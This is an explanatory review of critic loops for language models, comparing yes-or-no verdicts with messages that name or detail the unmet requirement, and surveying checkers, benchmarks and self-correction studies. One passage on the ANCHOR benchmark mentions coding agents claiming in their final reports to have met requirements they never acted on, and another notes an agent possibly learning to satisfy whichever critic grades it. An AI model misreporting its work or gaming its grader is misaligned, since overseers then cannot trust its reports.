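# External critics for language models: does naming the unmet requirement help more than a yes-or-no verdict?

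## What is a critic loop, and what can a critic say?

A critic loop is a way of improving a language model's answer after the model has written it. The model drafts an answer to an instruction, a critic checks the draft and returns a message, and the model revises the draft with that message added to its input. The cycle repeats until the draft passes the check or the attempts run out. The loop involves no training, so the model's parameters stay the same and only its input changes. Researchers have used such loops on computer programs, arithmetic, factual questions, offensive language, and instructions that set several conditions at once.

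A critic can be almost anything that can examine a draft and report on it: a script that counts words, a topic classifier, a search engine, another language model, or the same model with a different prompt. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) compares the language model to a patient, the critic to a doctor and the revision to a treatment. The survey classifies feedback by its source and, separately, by its format. A counting script can return only "fail", and a model criticising itself can produce a page of advice, so comparing tools with self-criticism does not show whether a detailed message helps more than a terse one.

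### One instruction, step by step

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Verify-Refine*, illustrate their loop with an instruction that carries three requirements. A requirement is one condition that an answer can meet or miss; most papers call it a constraint. Here the text must be about fashion or style, it must have at least five sentences, and it must have exactly four bullet points. Suppose the model's draft is on topic and long enough but has only two bullets. The loop then runs like this:

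1. The model splits the instruction into its three requirements and picks a tool for each: a topic classifier, a sentence counter, and a bullet counter set to four.
2. The model writes the draft.
3. The tools check it. The classifier and the sentence counter return "true". The bullet counter finds two bullets.
4. The model receives a message about the bullets, along with the original instruction and its own draft.
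5. The model revises, and all the tools check the new version.
6. The loop ends when every tool returns "true" or the model has used up its attempts.

Critic loops limit attempts in different ways. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024), which describes a similar loop for instructions with several requirements, sets a maximum number of rounds for the whole process. Zhang and colleagues instead limit failures in a row. They allow five trials, and the count resets each time a revision fixes the requirement it targeted. When a revision fails to do so, the loop discards it and the model tries again from the earlier draft. A draft with three faults could therefore go through fifteen revisions before the loop stops.

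### Four messages for the same failure

The bullet counter knows how many bullets the draft has, but the designer of the loop decides how much of that reaches the model.

| Kind of feedback | What the model receives | What the model must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| None (resampling) | The original instruction again | Everything, including the fact that an earlier draft failed |
| Verdict | "The answer does not meet all the requirements." | Which requirement failed, by how much, and what to change |
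| Named failure | "The answer does not meet this requirement: exactly four bullet points." | How many bullets the draft has, and whether to add or cut |
| Detailed feedback | "The answer has two bullet points; add two more." | What the two new bullets should be about |

How much detailed feedback adds to naming the failed requirement depends on the requirement. A response that fails "exactly four bullet points" may have too many or too few, so a model given only the name still has to count them. A response can fail "at least five sentences" only by having too few, so the name is enough to show that it needs more. For a ban on commas, the useful extra detail is where the commas are.

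### Stopping, locating and repairing

A critic can decide when to stop, locate the failure, and suggest a repair. Each of these can raise the success rate without the other two, though this is easy to overlook in the case of stopping.

If a model meets every requirement in a quarter of its drafts, and a reliable checker keeps any draft that passes, the chance that at least one of five independent drafts passes is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. This gain comes entirely from selection, since the model learns nothing about its mistakes. Real gains are usually smaller because the model always fails on some instructions. If it succeeds in half of its drafts on half of the instructions and never on the rest, its single-draft rate is still 25%, but five drafts raise it to only 48%. A stopping signal also protects a good draft from further editing.

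When the critic identifies the failure, the model can keep what already works, which in the fashion example is the topic and the sentence count. Because the critic also suggests a repair, the model doesn't have to do the counting and subtraction itself.

A fair test of any one job has to hold the others fixed. Resampling is the control for stopping, since it uses the same checker and the same number of attempts but sends the model no message. With a verdict, the model also sees the failed draft and learns that it failed. Naming the failure adds its location, so comparing a named failure with a verdict tests whether naming the unmet requirement helps. An experiment that compares a loop with tools to a single unaided draft measures the combined effect of all these differences and cannot show which of them caused any improvement.

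The careful design used by Zhang and colleagues still doesn't fully isolate the effect of the critic's message. They give resampling five drafts in total, while their own loop has the counter that resets. The difference in running time looks small in practice. On 20 instructions with six requirements each, resampling took about 32 seconds per instruction and their loop about 34. Their full system also shows the model stored examples of earlier successful repairs, so it differs from simpler loops in more than its message.

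### Where the early designs got their feedback

Four designs from 2022 and 2023 supply most of the vocabulary in this field, and they differ chiefly in where the feedback comes from.

In the action-based loop of *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between written thoughts and actions, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. For factual questions, the actions were searches and look-ups in a simple Wikipedia interface, with a limit of seven steps on one dataset and five on another. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, the feedback was the game's reply to each command. No separate critic graded the answer. A search result can expose a mistake, but it provides evidence about the world rather than a judgement of the draft. In a hand-labelled sample of ReAct's failures, 23% came from searches that returned nothing helpful. *On the Brittle Foundations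 of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed the method's success in tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the problem at hand.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a reflection-only loop, in which one model wrote a draft, criticised it and revised it with no outside source of feedback. Each of the three steps had its own prompt, and the model could see its earlier drafts and criticisms over at most four rounds. Examples in the prompt showed the model how to write feedback that was "specific", meaning it picked out the phrase to change, and "actionable", meaning it proposed a change. These correspond closely to locating and repairing. In one example, the model had written a program that added up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. In its feedback, it attributed the slowness to the program's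 loop and recommended the formula n(n+1)/2. The design depends on the model diagnosing its own errors correctly, and models check their own work poorly.

Reflexion often appears in the same category, though its original design relied heavily on outside signals. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divided the work between an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a model that turns the score into written advice, which is stored in a small memory for the actor to read before trying again. For factual questions, the evaluator compared the answer with the answer key and returned a yes or a no. In ALFWorld, one version of the evaluator was a hand-written rule that triggered reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and the computer ran them.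 In most of these cases, something outside the model supplied a bare signal, and the model had to work out where the error was and how to fix it.

Shinn and colleagues also tested which part mattered, using GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full system solved 68%. With reflection but no tests, the system solved 52%, because the agent could not recognise a finished program and went on to damage correct ones. With tests but no written reflection, it solved 60%. These results are consistent with the idea that the agent needs both a signal to stop and a diagnosis, but the full system solved only four more problems than GPT-4 alone. Removing the tests also took away two things at once, the signal to stop and the information about which cases failed.

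In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a language model checked its factual answers against a search engine, ran its mathematical programs in a Python interpreter, and sent its prose to a service that scores text for toxicity. It then used the results to write a correction, for up to three rounds on factual questions and four on the other tasks. The interpreter returned an error message or a computed result. The toxicity scorer produced messages such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult", which give the type of fault and its size.

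In one of their side experiments, on a set of school arithmetic problems, ChatGPT's first programs were right 72.5% of the time, and correction with the interpreter raised that to 78.2%. Using an answer key to limit the corrections to wrong answers raised it to 83.9%, so leaving correct answers alone added as much accuracy as the corrections had. In another experiment, on factual questions, the model wrote fresh answers as a control and the answer key selected the best. Correcting the wrong answers beat this resampling by 4.5 percentage points for one model and 3.3 for another, averaged over three datasets. On one of the three, however, ChatGPT did slightly better by resampling, at 82.0% against 80.9%.

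Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) still organise part of their survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, around the division between self-criticism and criticism based on outside evidence. They add that accurate tool output does not guarantee an accurate diagnosis. For example, a model can read a correct error report and blame the wrong line.

Later work has used the names of these systems for different designs. Zhang and colleagues use three of the names for rival methods in their experiments, adapted to instructions with several requirements. Their "Reflexion" has the model assess its own answer without a tool. Their "ReAct" runs the tools but gives the model only a verdict, a single yes or no for the whole instruction. Their "CRITIC" names only the requirement that failed, so its messages are shorter than the toxicity messages in the original. The results for these versions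 help compare kinds of message but provide little evidence about the original systems.

### Measuring success when an instruction has several requirements

Once an instruction has more than one requirement, there are two natural ways to score a set of answers. The all-pass rate is the share of instructions for which the answer meets every requirement:

$$\text{all-pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i} c_{ij}$$

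Here N is the number of instructions, mᵢ is the number of requirements in instruction i, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer meets requirement j and 0 if it does not. Because the formula multiplies the scores within an instruction, a single zero wipes out the rest. The alternative is to average them, which gives the share of single requirements met:

$$\text{share met} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} c_{ij}$$

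The all-pass rate is called the "hard satisfaction rate" in *FollowBench* (2023), "prompt-level" accuracy in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), and the "instruction satisfaction rate" in *CFBench* (2024), *SciMIF* (2026), and the work of Zhang and colleagues.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how far the two measures can differ. The model has to write a text about music that meets six requirements: use the word "artists", highlight at least one key point, write fewer than five sentences, use the letter e at least four times, include at least three placeholders in square brackets, and write at least 23 words. Its draft has six sentences, so it breaks the sentence limit, but it meets the other five requirements. The draft therefore scores 83% on the share of requirements met and counts as zero in the all-pass rate.

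The tool's message gave the sentence count and an instruction to reduce it by at least two, so the model joined two sentences and deleted another. The deleted sentence contained one of the draft's four placeholders. The revision still passed because three was the minimum. If the sentence had contained two placeholders, the revision would have met the sentence limit but failed the placeholder requirement, so the loop has to check every requirement again after each revision.

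Two models can meet the same share of requirements on average but differ in how often they meet all of them. Suppose one model always meets five of six requirements, while another meets all six half the time and four the other half. Both meet 83% of single requirements, but the first has an all-pass rate of zero and the second has 50%. The second model is far more useful for a form, a legal template or output that another program must read. In *MDP-GRPO*, Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) argue for the all-pass rate because an answer with one violation is often unusable in such settings. However, the all-pass rate gives no credit for partial progress, so a loop that raises an answer from two requirements met to five leaves the score unchanged.

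In practice, models meet single requirements much more often than they meet every requirement in an instruction. On the full set of instructions in *CFBench*, DeepSeek-V3 met 89.0% of single requirements but met all of them on 64.8% of instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, typically met four out of six requirements without feedback, but met all six on only 6.3% of instructions.

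## How does a tool work out which requirement failed?

The bullet counter in the fashion example can identify the failed requirement only because the system has already turned the user's prose into a list of requirements and attached the counter to one of them. Error localisation is the term papers use for finding the requirement, step or part of an answer that is at fault. Deciding what to check is usually harder than writing the check, which is often a few lines of code.

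### From an instruction to a message

Zhang and colleagues divide the work between the language model and ordinary code. Suppose a user asks for a few lines about television, written entirely in JSON (a structured data format) and without the word "show". Divide-Verify-Refine, their system, handles the request in five steps:

1. The model lists the requirements, one per line. Its prompt contains worked examples and tells it to ignore the writing task itself, so the list has two lines: the whole answer in JSON, and no "show".
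2. For each line, the model picks a checker from a menu of 21, with names such as "JSON format", "exclude keyword" and "sentence count constraint".
3. The model fills in the checker's settings. The keyword checker needs the forbidden word, and a sentence counter would need a number and a direction, such as "at least 5".
4. Each checker runs on the draft. Most are short Python scripts that search for patterns or count words, sentences and paragraphs. For requirements about topic or sentiment, the system uses small classifiers that other researchers have already trained.
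5. If the draft fails a check, the checker returns a detailed message like the one about the missing bullet points.

The model reads and classifies, and code does the counting because language models count badly. If the model misreads something in the first three steps, the message still sounds confident, because the code measures whatever the settings specify.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often four models chose the right checkers. In the table, "exact match" is the share of instructions for which the model chose all the checkers it needed and no others. Precision is the share of chosen checkers that were correct, and recall is the share of needed checkers that the model chose.

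| Model | Exact match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.9% | 93.0% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 94.7% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4% | 98.4% | 96.4% |

All four models left out a needed checker more often than they added a wrong one. Mistral-7B missed nearly a fifth of the checkers it needed. When a checker is missing, the critic cannot name its requirement as failed, and the loop may stop with that requirement still unmet. The scores also don't cover the third step, so a model that chose the sentence counter but set it to "at most 5" instead of "at least 5" would still get full marks.

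A set of 21 tools is small, so Zhang and colleagues expanded it to 2,000 by adding invented ones, such as a validator for citation styles. Llama-3.1-8B described the tool it needed, a search step shortlisted the ten closest matches, and the model picked one. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.1% with 100 tools to 91.7% with 2,000. Those figures are for one requirement at a time. If there were six requirements and errors were independent, 91.7% accuracy on each would mean the model chose correctly for all six about 59% of the time.

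If no suitable checker exists, a stronger model can write one. GPT-4o wrote scripts for all 21 types, and 20 of them worked. The other, which looks for a title, failed when the title was blank. These requirements are easy to check, though, and checks written for a more varied set were less reliable. For *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), a human reviewer examined 100 model-written checks, some written as code and some as prompts for a model judge. The reviewer found 81 faithful to the requirement, 11 unclear and 8 wrong. Conditional rules caused the most trouble. For the rule "always deliver tool calls using XML tags", the model tended to write a check that required at least one tool call, so an answer that needed no tools would fail.

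### Combining the checks with logic

Divide-Verify-Refine treats an instruction as a list in which every item must pass, but many instructions have more structure. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to describe a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. A checker that put "in English" and "in Chinese" on the same list would fail any answer written in only one language.

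Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, describe a system called NSVIF that represents an instruction as a logical formula. Let a stand for "the painting contains an animal", e for "the description is in English" and c for "the description is in Chinese". The request then becomes:

$$(a \rightarrow e) \land (\lnot a \rightarrow c)$$

The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The Mona Lisa contains no animal, so a is false. The left half of the formula is then true whatever language the answer is in, and the answer passes if it is in Chinese.

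To build the formula, a language model extracts the requirements and writes a program for Z3, a solver for logical problems. The model writes a Python script for each requirement it decides code can check, such as a word count or a required title. For requirements about meaning, such as tone, it writes a short prompt for a language model that acts as judge. If a script still crashes after three repair attempts (the default), the judge checks that requirement instead. Z3 then combines the results according to the formula. The output includes a verdict, the requirement that failed, and the code or the judge's reasoning behind that finding.

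Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 items. Each item had an English writing instruction with two to ten requirements, an answer, and a label for whether the answer met them all. NSVIF reached an F1 score of 94.8% with GPT-4.1, while a plain judge using the same model scored 69.1%. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that were accepted. The plain judge wrongly accepted 347 of the 429 faulty answers and wrongly rejected 2 of the 391 correct ones. NSVIF wrongly accepted 23 and wrongly rejected 18. The plain judge's F1 score was only slightly better than the 64.6% a checker would get by accepting every answer.

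Unlike the plain judge, NSVIF checks each requirement separately and uses code for the countable ones. To isolate the effect of the code, Su and colleagues ran a version that kept the formula and the solver but had GPT-4.1 check every requirement. It scored 84.0%. Separate checks and logic therefore account for about 15 points of the improvement, and code for the other 11. Part of the 15 points may come from making the model consider each requirement. A rival method without a solver, in which the model played several roles that listed and debated the requirements, scored 78.9%.

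However, the benchmark favours checking by code. Su and colleagues produced faulty answers by removing a countable requirement from the instruction before the model wrote its answer. Many of the faults were therefore wrong word counts or overlong sentences, which a script catches easily. Tone and topic were the only requirements that concerned meaning. Su and colleagues chose these two as the least subjective and left out qualities such as clarity and fluency.

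NSVIF still accepted 23 faulty answers and rejected 18 correct ones. In all 23 cases, GPT-4.1 had altered the answer while passing it to the checker, and the altered version met the requirements. Code that passed the answer along directly would avoid this. Of the 18 correct answers, 12 were rejected because the model misjudged a requirement about meaning. Four were rejected after the model could not produce a working script and fell back on the model judge, one because the model had invented a requirement, and one because the model had altered the answer.

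With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, NSVIF's F1 score was only 37.3%, below the plain judge's 66.6%. The model found all the requirements in 734 of the 820 instructions, but it misclassified at least one requirement in 508. For example, it treated the topic as something code could check and wrote a script that looked for the word "education". An essay about schools that never used the word would fail. As a result, NSVIF accepted only 24.5% of the correct answers. It still gave the right verdict more often than the plain judge, at 60.4% against 54.1%, because it caught many more of the faulty answers, and F1 doesn't count correct rejections. In a critic loop, though, it would send three out of four good drafts back for needless revision.

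With GPT-4.1, NSVIF also used about 159,000 input tokens (pieces of words) per item, compared with about 1,000 for the plain judge. Divide-Verify-Refine reuses saved scripts instead of writing new ones each time, but it can check only the requirements those scripts cover.

### Reading the request with fixed rules

A system can also extract requirements without a language model. *Logical AI OS* (Yuan, 2026) uses fixed rules to find requirements in Chinese prompts, such as length, number of items, format, and required or forbidden words. Extracting and checking the requirements together take at most 0.035 seconds per prompt. When the system misreads a request, a developer can find the rule responsible and change it.

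Fixed rules can miss requests that are worded in unfamiliar ways. Yuan tested them on two sets of sentences with phrasings they did not cover, and they recognised 22 of 35 requests in the first test and 32 of 38 in the second. Each test also had 40 sentences that only looked like requests, for example because they reported what someone else had said. The rules misclassified six of these as requests in each test. Yuan considers this worse than missing a request. A missed request leaves the user no worse off than having no critic, but a false one makes the model rewrite an answer that had nothing wrong with it.

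Fixed rules can also detect requests that contradict each other, so that no revision can satisfy them all. Yuan's rules found 13 of 15 such conflicts in one test and 8 of 10 in the other, with no false alarms. Su and colleagues acknowledge that impossible instructions could make a loop built on NSVIF retry forever.

A checker can read the request correctly and still measure the answer wrongly. Yuan had two AI models audit the original checker's verdicts. For requirements about the answer's structure, such as the number of items in a list, the first auditor found only 30 of 94 "violated" verdicts correct. In 49 cases the checker had measured wrongly, for example by failing to recognise a numbered list or to count the entries in a JSON array. In the other 15, it had misread the request. Checks on length and forbidden characters were much more reliable.

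### Compiling a project's written rules

Many of a coding agent's requirements are in the project's documentation rather than the user's request. Software projects often keep an AGENTS.md file that specifies which commands agents should use, how to format code, and which parts of the program may depend on which others. *CONTEXTCOV* (Sharma, 2026) converts this file into checks before the agent starts work.

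The meaning of a line in these files can depend on the headings above it. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to tests of the backend, so ContextCov records the headings, and a model rewrites the line as a rule that makes sense on its own. The system sorts the rules into four groups: commands, patterns in the source code, the structure of the program, and design principles that depend on the programmer's intent. A model writes Python checks for the first three groups. A model judge checks the rules about intent, but it can only issue a warning. If an agent adds unnecessary brackets to a line of code, it gets a message with the rule, the file and line number, and the corrected code.

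Of the 781 generated checks, 780 could be parsed as valid code. To see whether they checked the right things, Sharma ran them on 12 existing projects, where they flagged 5,435 possible violations. Human annotators examined a random sample of 384 and confirmed 82.8%. The test did not measure how many real violations the checks missed.

Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026) used a similar process in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* to build a benchmark from the documentation of 12 open-source projects. They extracted 1,759 rules, but only 989 concerned something they could observe in an agent's work. They turned each of the 823 mandatory rules among these into a script. Of these scripts, 294 determine exactly whether the agent followed the rule, while the other 529 look for a visible sign that it did. For example, the web framework Django requires commit messages (short descriptions of code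 changes) to be in the past tense. The script accepts a message if its leading verb ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. This crude test agreed with a reader on 99.6% of 3,661 messages.

Not all the scripts were that accurate. Two reviewers checked a sample of 150 and accepted about 87%, after adjusting for the size of each project. When they disagreed about a script, the most common reason was that it applied its rule to cases the rule did not cover. As with the rule about XML tags, deciding when a rule applies can be harder than checking whether the agent followed it.

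Designers of these systems disagree about what to do with vague rules. Sharma interprets them strictly. Given the instruction "Use pnpm", which names one tool for installing software packages, ContextCov blocks npm, yarn and bun throughout the project. Sharma argues that developers can correct an overly strict check by making the instruction more precise, whereas unnoticed violations accumulate. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *TellOnce*. Their system turns a user's corrections into lasting rules for a coding agent, but leaves a rule inactive if its meaning is ambiguous. If the rule is clear but no reliable check is available, the agent receives it only as guidance. Before the system uses a new check, one model call writes examples of compliance, violation and cases where the rule does not apply. A separate call labels the examples without seeing the intended answers,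 and the check must classify every example correctly.

### Requirements that resist checking

Code can settle only a minority of the requirements in complex instructions. Wen and colleagues wrote a yes-or-no question for each requirement in their benchmark and compared automatic answers with human ones on a sample of 200 instructions. Coded rules could settle only 17% of the questions. On those, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 82.0% of the time, and adding the rules raised agreement to 95.4%. On the remaining questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 86.3% of the time. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports similar limits for requirements about meaning and about business or legal matters. A GPT-4o-mini judge's agreement was 0.82 with one human expert and 0.83 with another, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94.

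Model judges do better on objective requirements that involve no counting. In the coding tasks of *ANCHOR* (2026), a model judge agreed best with human reviewers on requirements such as which files the agent could change. Agreement on these was 0.86 on a scale that corrects for chance, compared with 0.78 overall. But the judge was too lenient when an agent acknowledged a requirement in its final report without having acted on it.

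*The Stability Trap* (2026), like NSVIF, recommends using code to check countable requirements and a model to judge tone and style. But it found that a model judge can reach the same verdict repeatedly while giving different reasons. That matters little if the critic returns only a verdict, but a critic that explains what to change could give different advice about the same draft.

Some requirements look checkable by counting words but depend on meaning. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) puts forbidden terms in this category, because a text search cannot distinguish using a term from restating the ban or denying that the term applies. A search for "animal testing" would flag a research plan that includes the promise "no animal testing".

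Requirements can also depend on one another. In the painting example, an answer that follows the wrong branch also fails any requirements attached to the right one. Wen and colleagues build this into their scoring:

$$r'_q = r_q \land \bigwedge_{p \in \mathrm{Dep}(q)} r_p$$

Here r_q is the result for requirement q on its own, and Dep(q) is the set of requirements that q depends on. The final result r'_q is a pass only if q and every requirement in Dep(q) pass. With this rule, the automatic scores matched people's judgments of which of two answers was better in 61.4% of cases, up from 57.4% without it. A critic that ignored these dependencies could report several failures when the model had made only one mistake.

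Zhang and colleagues tested only independent requirements and list this as a limitation. Their example is an instruction that asks for four bullet points with two sentences each. A draft with two bullets of three sentences each needs two more bullets and one fewer sentence in each existing bullet. Divide-Verify-Refine repairs one requirement at a time but has no rule for deciding which to repair first.

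## Can the model find the failed requirement without a tool?

Building a checker for every requirement takes work, and some requirements are hard to check with code. A reflection-only loop avoids the need for checkers by having the model examine its own draft. The model must then notice that the draft has failed, find the fault and repair it. Researchers have tested these abilities separately since 2023, and models have usually struggled with the first two.

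### Reviewing an answer with and without an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again based on the review. The tasks were school arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about common sense, and questions that require several facts. In one version, the process stopped once the answer matched an answer key. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. Both versions allowed two rounds.

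| Model and task | First answer | After self-correction, no key | After self-correction, with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, facts | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, facts | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

The answer key was used to keep right answers and give the model another attempt at wrong ones, without showing where the error was. Some of the gain is therefore the kind that resampling also produces. On multiple-choice questions, for example, a model that switches to another option will sometimes pick the right one.

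Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its arithmetic answers, and it made right answers wrong more often than it corrected wrong ones. GPT-4 had similar trouble when it criticised its own graph colourings and plans. The drop in arithmetic accuracy varied by model, from 62.0% to 36.5% for Llama-2-70B but from 91.5% to 90.0% for GPT-4-Turbo. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review prompt on these two models, and none raised accuracy. They tested all models except GPT-3.5 on samples of 100 or 200 questions, so GPT-4's drop in arithmetic amounts to 13 questions.

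When several copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another, they did better on arithmetic than a single answer but worse than a majority vote among independent answers. With nine answers each, the debate reached 83.0% and the vote reached 88.2%.

Huang and colleagues also re-examined one of the successes reported for Self-Refine, on a task where the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. Madaan and colleagues had reported that self-correction raised the share of words used from 44.0% to 67.0%. But their first prompt did not make clear that the text had to include every word; only the feedback step did. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of the words in its first draft, and self-correction then lowered the share to 75.1%. Most of the original gain came from stating a requirement that the first prompt had left unclear.

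Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning. They accept that self-correction can improve style and safety, because a model can often recognise an offensive reply even when it cannot recognise a faulty calculation.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models can find reasoning errors and whether they can correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, each labelled with its first mistake, if any. A program labelled the solutions to one kind of puzzle, and people without special training labelled the rest, agreeing almost perfectly with one another.

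Five models then tried to find the first mistake. GPT-4 did best, reaching 52.9% when it judged the steps one at a time. PaLM 2 reached 24.7% at most, even though it had written the solutions.

In a second experiment, Tyen and colleagues used the labels to help PaLM 2 repair its solutions. Their system deleted the first mistaken step and everything after it, and PaLM 2 continued from there. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a random step.

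| Puzzle | GPT-4 found the first mistake | PaLM 2 fixed wrong answers from the true place | PaLM 2 fixed wrong answers from a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 44.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 65.3% | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 67.7% | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 42.7% | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 44.3% | 18.1% | 5.2% |

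Using the true location of the error fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as using a random location. PaLM 2 also had a chance to rewrite in the random-location control, so the difference comes from the location. Most wrong answers stayed wrong, though. PaLM 2 also never read a diagnosis, because the system only removed the faulty part. The experiment is therefore evidence that locating errors helps, but it does not test how well a model can use a written message about them.

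Telling a model the correct location of a mistake can still do harm if most of its answers are already right. A solution may contain a mistake and reach the right answer anyway, and rewriting it can lose that answer. In the object-tracking puzzle, the procedure made 6.7% of right answers wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that it would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

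With simulated error-finders that were less accurate, the gains exceeded the losses on most of the puzzles once the finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time, which is above GPT-4's overall accuracy. A small classifier trained on the other puzzles beat PaLM 2's simplest prompt on four of the five, but its best score was only 37.7%.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models failed to reliably locate errors in students' work, even when they had a reference solution.

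### Checking simple requirements

Zhang and colleagues showed three models a response and a single requirement, and asked whether the response met it. Mistral-7B was right 53.1% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 55.7% and Llama-3-8B 56.8%, which they compare to random guessing. In their illustration, a model checks a word count, which should be easier than checking a chain of reasoning, but it counts 85 words in a 125-word response and concludes that the response is under the limit of 100. The models' low accuracy helps explain why the reflection-only method in the main experiment barely improved on having no feedback.

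These are small models, but larger ones also miss a lot. Su and colleagues' plain GPT-4.1 judge accepted four out of five faulty answers, though checking each requirement separately helped a lot. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kamoi and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 overlooked many errors in model-written answers and did much worse than people.

*ReFlect* (Fan Huang, 2026) tested having models check their work as they went. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each attempted 60 problems from six areas, including software repair, competition mathematics and household planning. After every three steps, the model had to complete a five-point checklist that included consistency and unsupported assumptions. The checklist changed one answer across the 120 runs. In 90 of 100 audited checklists, the model had found nothing wrong.

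The checklist did not beat plain step-by-step reasoning or ReAct in any area for either model. With only ten problems per area, no single comparison means much, but the result was the same in all of them. Some failures had little to do with judgement. Llama often did not follow the checklist's format, and the extra text cut off a quarter of its runs. Later tests tried 24 ways of prompting the same two models for a check. The models accepted at least 76% of wrong answers, even when one model checked the other's work.

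### A model critic against executable checks

Sharma compared a more capable model as critic with ContextCov's executable checks. GPT-5.2 worked as a coding agent on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues from 12 Python projects. The agent always had the project's rules in an AGENTS.md file, which a model had compiled from the project's documentation and settings.

In the first version of the experiment, the agent received no further feedback. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 compared each proposed change with the rules and wrote a criticism. In the third, ContextCov ran its checks and returned any violations it found. The second and third versions allowed up to five rounds of feedback.

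| Feedback | Final changes with no violations | Average violations | Average feedback rounds | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the prompt | 67.0% | 0.62 | – | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.3% | 1.01 | 2.85 | 52.3% |
| Executable checks | 88.3% | 0.14 | 1.67 | 57.3% |

The comparison changes who gives the feedback as well as how specific it is. Claude can also name a broken rule and quote the line that breaks it, so the gap of 38 percentage points does not measure the value of a more specific message. Claude was criticising another model's work, so the loop was not strictly reflection-only.

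The scoring favours ContextCov because the same checks gave the agent its feedback and measured its compliance. ContextCov also blocks forbidden commands before they run, which removes some violations whether or not the agent understands the message.

Sharma also had Claude grade the final changes. Claude passed 30.1% of those made with ContextCov, 29.2% of those made without feedback, and 50.3% of those revised with its own feedback. The agent may have learned to satisfy whichever critic it had. However, for the changes revised with Claude's feedback, Sharma reports that both graders found 151 out of 300 clean and an average of 1.01 violations. Sharma does not explain why the results are identical, so the 50.3% compliance figure needs some caution.

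The number of issues resolved is better evidence, because it comes from the benchmark's own tests. The agent resolved 172 issues with executable checks, 157 with Claude's criticism and 159 with neither. The advantage of the checks is statistically significant in both comparisons (p = 0.046 and p = 0.031), though Sharma did not correct for multiple comparisons.

### Wrong diagnoses that stay in memory

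If an agent stores its self-criticism for later attempts, one wrong diagnosis can mislead it repeatedly. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for this in published logs of Reflexion agents that used GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld. They call an agent's memory "frozen" if at least half of its reflections after the first are near copies of earlier ones.

In ALFWorld, the household game, this happened in 16 of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, or 32%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it happened in 55 of 67 cases, or 82%. Agents in both settings learned only whether the attempt had succeeded. In programming, where the agent could see which tests had failed, it happened in 4 of 23 cases, or 17%. Dixit and colleagues also report 46% for factual questions, but that is the share of questions the agent never answered correctly, so it does not measure repeated diagnoses.

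The repeated reflections were often badly wrong. None of the 121 reflections from the 16 frozen ALFWorld tasks mentioned the object the agent was supposed to find. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. In the frozen WebShop cases, more than half of the reflections were vague, describing a mistake such as clicking the wrong item without identifying which requirement on size, colour or price the item had failed.

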